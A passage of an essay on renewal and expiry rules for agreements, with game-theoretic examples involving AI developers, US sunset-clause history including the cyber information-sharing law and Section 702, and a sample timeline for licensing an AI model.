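Under *affirmative renewal*, an arrangement ends unless both parties sign again. Under *automatic renewal*, it continues unless one of them objects. The rules differ only when a party does nothing. Suppose each of two developers has a 70 percent chance of wanting renewal enough to act, a 10 percent chance of opposing it, and a 20 percent chance of doing nothing because its managers are busy or can't agree. If the developers decide independently, they renew 49 percent of the time under the affirmative rule and 81 percent under the automatic one. By the formula above, the affirmative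 rule would deter a breach worth up to 23 points, and the automatic rule would deter one worth up to 102.

Automatic renewal can also protect a party that has breached the arrangement, since the other party has to notice the breach and object in time. So if an inspector has reported a breach, the arrangement should continue only if both parties sign.

With *early renewal*, the parties decide well before the term ends, say at the end of month 9. If they renew, breaching in months 10 to 12 is no more tempting than in any other month, because another year of cooperation follows. If they refuse, both know that only three months remain, and in strict theory they breach at once and each loses 6 points. An early refusal is still useful because it leaves time to negotiate a replacement or prepare for the pact's end, but the parties then need another reason to comply for the last three months, such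 as a bond.

A *rolling term* extends automatically until one side gives notice. Before then, no month is known to be the last, so cooperation can survive as it does when the end date is random. The end-game starts when notice is given, because both sides then know the end date, and it lasts for the whole notice period. Six months' notice gives the other side more time to prepare than one month does, but it also makes the end-game longer.

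A party that has decided to leave also has a reason not to say so. It gets 5 points that month if it breaches first, while the other party still trusts it, but only 1 if it gives notice and both then breach. Drafters can reduce that temptation by rewarding an orderly exit, for instance by returning a deposit only to a party that gave notice and passed a final inspection.

Staggering means giving duties different end dates. Suppose the limit on training expires in June and the duty to share test results expires in December. A developer that breached the limit in its last weeks could lose six more months of its rival's test results. That threat works only if the rival would otherwise have kept sharing them. If the second duty has no prospect of renewal, in theory compliance with it breaks down before its end date, so it can't protect the first. Staggering works best when all the duties are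 renewable, because some of them are then always in the middle of their terms. The Iran deal showed the danger of letting the means of enforcement expire first.

A hidden or random end date removes the known last month, and the students in Normann and Wallace's experiment showed no clear fall in cooperation at the end when the last round was random. But such end dates suit few real arrangements. A hospital can't build a service on a model whose licence might end without warning, and whoever picks a hidden date has an advantage over everyone who doesn't know it. A regulator can get some of the benefit by keeping the end date public and choosing the date of the final inspection at random.

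### Leverage and the reversion point

Parties that want to renew still have to agree on terms, and each one's bargaining position depends on what it would get without a deal. Suppose a renewed pact yields a total of 6 points a month for two developers, who can divide them by adjusting their shares of computing power. If the pact lapses, each gets 1 point a month. The *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard way to predict the outcome, gives each developer what it would have without a deal plus half of what the deal adds. The deal adds 4 points, so each developer gets 3.

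A has pulled ahead during the year, and an open race would now give it 2.5 points a month and B 0.5. Renewing the pact adds 3 points a month, split evenly, so A gets 4 and B gets 2. A hasn't breached the pact or threatened to. It gets better terms because a lapse would now hurt it less than it would hurt B. Each developer can see this coming in month 1, so if open racing resumes when the pact expires, both have a reason to spend the year preparing for it.

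The drafters could instead provide that the old terms continue if the talks fail. A then gains nothing by threatening to let the pact lapse. But B has no reason to accept any change, however outdated the terms become. When a pact restrains dangerous activity, keeping outdated terms is probably better than risking a lapse.

Another idea is to make failure to renew unpleasant for everyone, which should push the parties to agree, but this doesn't work reliably. US government funding is set up this way, since agencies without funding have to shut down much of their work. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that missing the 11 December deadline would mean the third funding lapse of the year. Each side may expect voters to blame the other, or think the other will give in first.

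### Deals at the last minute

People who have months to negotiate often settle in the final hours. In one sample of lawsuits, Williams (1983) found that 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13 percent on the day of the trial. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988), in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, found that agreements in laboratory experiments also bunched near the end of the allotted time, and that this timing varied much less between bargaining situations than the terms of the agreements did.

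If delay does little harm before the deadline, each side has reason to wait, because conceding early gives something away and a party may learn more by holding out. But a last-minute offer leaves no time for a reply, and a party may misjudge how far the other will go.

Shortening the talks seems to make this worse. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* reports an experiment in which time pressure hardly changed opening offers or concessions, but more pairs failed to agree. The effect on failures was stronger when the opening offers were further apart. Pairs under pressure were also less likely to settle on an equal split.

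A treaty or licence should have a decision date well before it expires, so that parties who leave agreement to the last minute still renew it in time. Missing the decision date needs its own consequence, or everyone will treat the expiry date as the real deadline. For example, a developer that hadn't agreed to new terms by a decision date of 1 November might have to stop taking on new customers.

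### How lawmakers have used end dates

Temporary laws are older than the term "sunset clause". Gersen (2007) notes in *Temporary Legislation* that by the mid-1770s most legislatures in the American colonies had standing committees to report on temporary laws due for renewal. In the first US Congress, Elbridge Gerry and James Madison wanted a tax on imports to have an end date. Some members thought it didn't need one because a later Congress could repeal the tax, but Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block a repeal. Congress adopted an end date.

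An end date mainly changes which side can win by blocking legislation, as Gerry had noticed. Opponents of a permanent law need the approval of both houses and usually the president to repeal it, but if the law has an end date, its supporters need that approval to extend it. Gersen argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in whether they continue if Congress does nothing, but that this difference is large because passing any law is so hard.

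Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for expiry when he defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for no more than two years at a time. He argued that lawmakers would have to debate the army again and vote in front of their constituents, and that the opposition would have a regular chance to raise the alarm. Gersen isn't convinced that this always works, because a temporary law may be easier to pass and lawmakers may look at it less carefully at renewal, so a bad policy could survive as a string of temporary laws.

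American laws with end dates provide examples of nearly every outcome. Congress gave the surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act a three-month extension in late 2005 and then renewed most of them in March 2006. It renewed the law on independent counsels several times before letting it end. It let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse, despite proposals to make the ban permanent. It passed its first bankruptcy law in 1800 for a term of five years and repealed it after three.

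That bankruptcy law had a well-chosen end date. It was to run for five years and then until the end of the next session of Congress, so it couldn't expire while lawmakers were away. It also provided that cases already under way would continue to completion.

### A cyber law that lapsed twice

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from antitrust and other liability when they share information about cyber threats with each other or the government. Lawfare (2025) explains that Congress added an end date, 30 September 2025, because the new powers caused significant concern. The main worry was privacy, but *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that recent reviews by inspectors found no companies or agencies sharing personal information in violation of the act.

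Renewing the act should have been easy, and members of both parties supported it. It lapsed anyway, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) lists three successive extensions, to the end of January, the end of September and 11 December, when government funding was also due to run out.

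Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act, held up a long renewal because he wanted an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, calling Paul "the impediment". The amendment has little to do with sharing threat data, but Paul could make it a condition of renewal because a lapse worried the act's supporters more than it worried him. If the act had been permanent, he would have had to win a majority for the amendment.

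The lapses seem to have done less damage than the supporters feared. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the fight had distracted people from other cybersecurity questions, and that the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting or expanding sharing. A study of existing members would miss this last effect, because they already have the staff and software to share data.

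The repeated deadlines also didn't lead lawmakers to update the act. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted that the first extension changed only the date. The act doesn't mention artificial intelligence, and Daniel would like it to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He suggested renewing the act for a medium term so that lawmakers could update it. Thirty-five industry groups have asked for an extension to 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (November 2026).

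Congress has set many measures to expire on the same few dates. On 7 December the Senate was preparing a package that could combine government funding with the annual defence bill, a farm bill, health measures and more. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said there was no time to pass them separately, while House leaders reportedly wanted a funding bill on its own (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). Bundling can help pass a measure that there is no time to consider separately, but it also makes that measure's passage depend on disputes about the rest of the package.

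The package could include Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. It expired on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) reported that the House had rejected an extension on 11 June and wasn't expected to vote again until 23 June. A clause like the one in the bankruptcy law of 1800 would have kept Section 702 in force until the end of the next session of Congress, which begins in January 2027.

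A court approved the Section 702 surveillance programme in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that existing authorizations remain valid until they expire, so collection can continue until March 2027. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told States Newsroom that he expected "no immediate consequences".

Perhaps for that reason, Congress still hadn't renewed Section 702 almost six months later, although it restored the cyber law after three days the second time it lapsed. The comparison is rough, because the surveillance law is far more controversial and Democrats also objected to the president's choice of intelligence chief. Still, while a gentle reversion point prevents a sudden loss, it also seems to weaken the deadline by letting negotiators put off the decision.

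### Expiry, or permanence with review

The best argument for expiry is that lawmakers know little about a new risk when they act on it. Gersen thinks temporary laws especially suit newly recognized risks, because they set a time to use what people have learned. AI fits that description. A rule written in 2026 may depend on measurements that nobody trusts by 2028, and without an end date lawmakers might never hear its critics.

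Rebecca Kysar disagrees. In *Lasting legislation* (2011), she argues that temporary laws tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process. The cyber law supports her on both points, though it is only one case. By 2025 there was useful new information about privacy and AI, but the end date didn't make Congress act on it.

An expiry date also encourages lobbying. Gersen points out that legislators can extract favours from groups that want a renewal, and that those groups can lobby for favours in return. If a safety rule had to be renewed every few years, developers with a great deal of money could try to block it each time, and the public would lose the rule if they succeeded once.

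A review without an expiry date avoids these problems but may achieve nothing. Gersen mentions a law that requires the Federal Communications Commission to review its telecommunications rules in every even-numbered year and consider whether competition has made them unnecessary. The rules stay in force during the review. Officials can treat such a review as a formality or miss its date. The US cybersecurity agency was due to finish its incident-reporting rule by October 2025, but more than a year later Bureaucracy Times reported that the rule was still under White House review.

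Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* examines emergency laws from the COVID-19 pandemic and treats the review as central to whether a sunset clause works. An expiry date alone only forces a vote, so lawmakers also need someone to collect evidence beforehand and time to read it. The committees in the colonial legislatures presumably served this purpose.

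*After the sunset* argues that temporary laws can affect compliance even after they end. A company that hired a testing team under a temporary rule might keep the team after the rule expires. But it would be unwise to rely on continued compliance with expensive duties, such as delaying a training run.

Whether an arrangement ends or continues when nobody acts to renew it should depend mostly on which mistake would be worse. Emergency powers and permissions to do something risky should end by default, while safety duties should continue. A duty to report serious incidents, for instance, is no less useful because Congress was too busy to renew it. The regulator can still be required to revise the details of the duty on set dates.

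A limit on computing power that stays at the same number becomes looser in effect each year, because better methods let developers train a more capable model with the same amount of computing power. The law could therefore lower the limit by a set percentage each year unless the regulator publishes a reasoned decision to do something else. Developers would then have a reason to want the review to happen on time and to bring evidence to it.

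The case for expiry is stronger for a pact between rivals, because they might never sign a permanent one. The parties can still make renewal automatic, let an outsider rule on breaches, and keep the old limits in force for a few months if talks fail.

### A twelve-month licence, date by date

Suppose a regulator licenses a developer to offer one model to the public from 1 January to 31 December 2027. Because this is a permission, it should lapse unless the regulator renews it. The dates below leave time for evidence and for a last-minute decision.

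| Date | What should happen | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | The developer says whether it will seek renewal | The regulator plans for the service to end |
| 1 September | The developer files test results, incident reports and an outside auditor's findings | The licence ends on 31 December |
| 15 September | The regulator says whether the file is complete | The file counts as complete |
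| 15 October | The regulator publishes its objections, and the developer has two weeks to answer | The decision date stays the same |
| 1 November | The regulator renews or refuses | Existing customers keep a limited service until 31 March at the latest |
| 31 December | The old licence ends | |

The renewal decision comes 60 days before the arrangement expires, the same notice Anthropic gives customers before retiring a model. A hospital or bank that depends on the model can use that time to test a replacement.

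The table has different defaults for the developer and the regulator. If the licence continued whenever the decision was late, a developer could benefit from filing an incomplete application and arguing about it. If the licence always lapsed, customers would lose the service because an office was short of staff, and a regulator could refuse an application by ignoring it. Under the limited service, the developer can't add customers or new abilities, so it still wants a decision. It also has to keep testing and reporting, and the regulator can stop the service at any time if it finds a serious danger. The three-month limit prevents a friendly regulator from renewing the licence by not making a decision.

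The file covers January to August, so the regulator decides without having seen the last four months of the year. Next year's file should begin in September 2027 so that the regulator reviews every month. The regulator also needs the power to revoke the renewal if it later finds a breach that occurred between September and December.

Suppose that, in the pact's points, the developer saves 2 a month by neglecting its safety duties in November and December, for a total of 4, and that a renewed licence is worth 24. The developer gains nothing on average from neglecting them if there is at least a 1 in 6 chance that the regulator will find out and revoke the renewal.

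Once the regulator has refused renewal, it has no renewal left to revoke. The developer knows on 1 November that its last day is 31 December, so the end-game incentive to neglect safety remains. The regulator should stop it from taking new customers, inspect it more often and keep holding its bond. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of exposing the neglect in each of the following twelve months, as in the earlier example, a bond of about 5.6 points would remove the gain from it.

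If the regulator has twenty licensees, it should spread their end dates over the year. It could then examine one or two files a month, and a shortage of staff in December would delay a few decisions instead of all of them. Each licensee would also see, before its own renewal, whether the regulator had been willing to refuse someone else.

A developer that plans to replace the model in January has no renewal to lose. The regulator can still give it something to lose by including the record of the old model's last four months in the file for the new model's licence.
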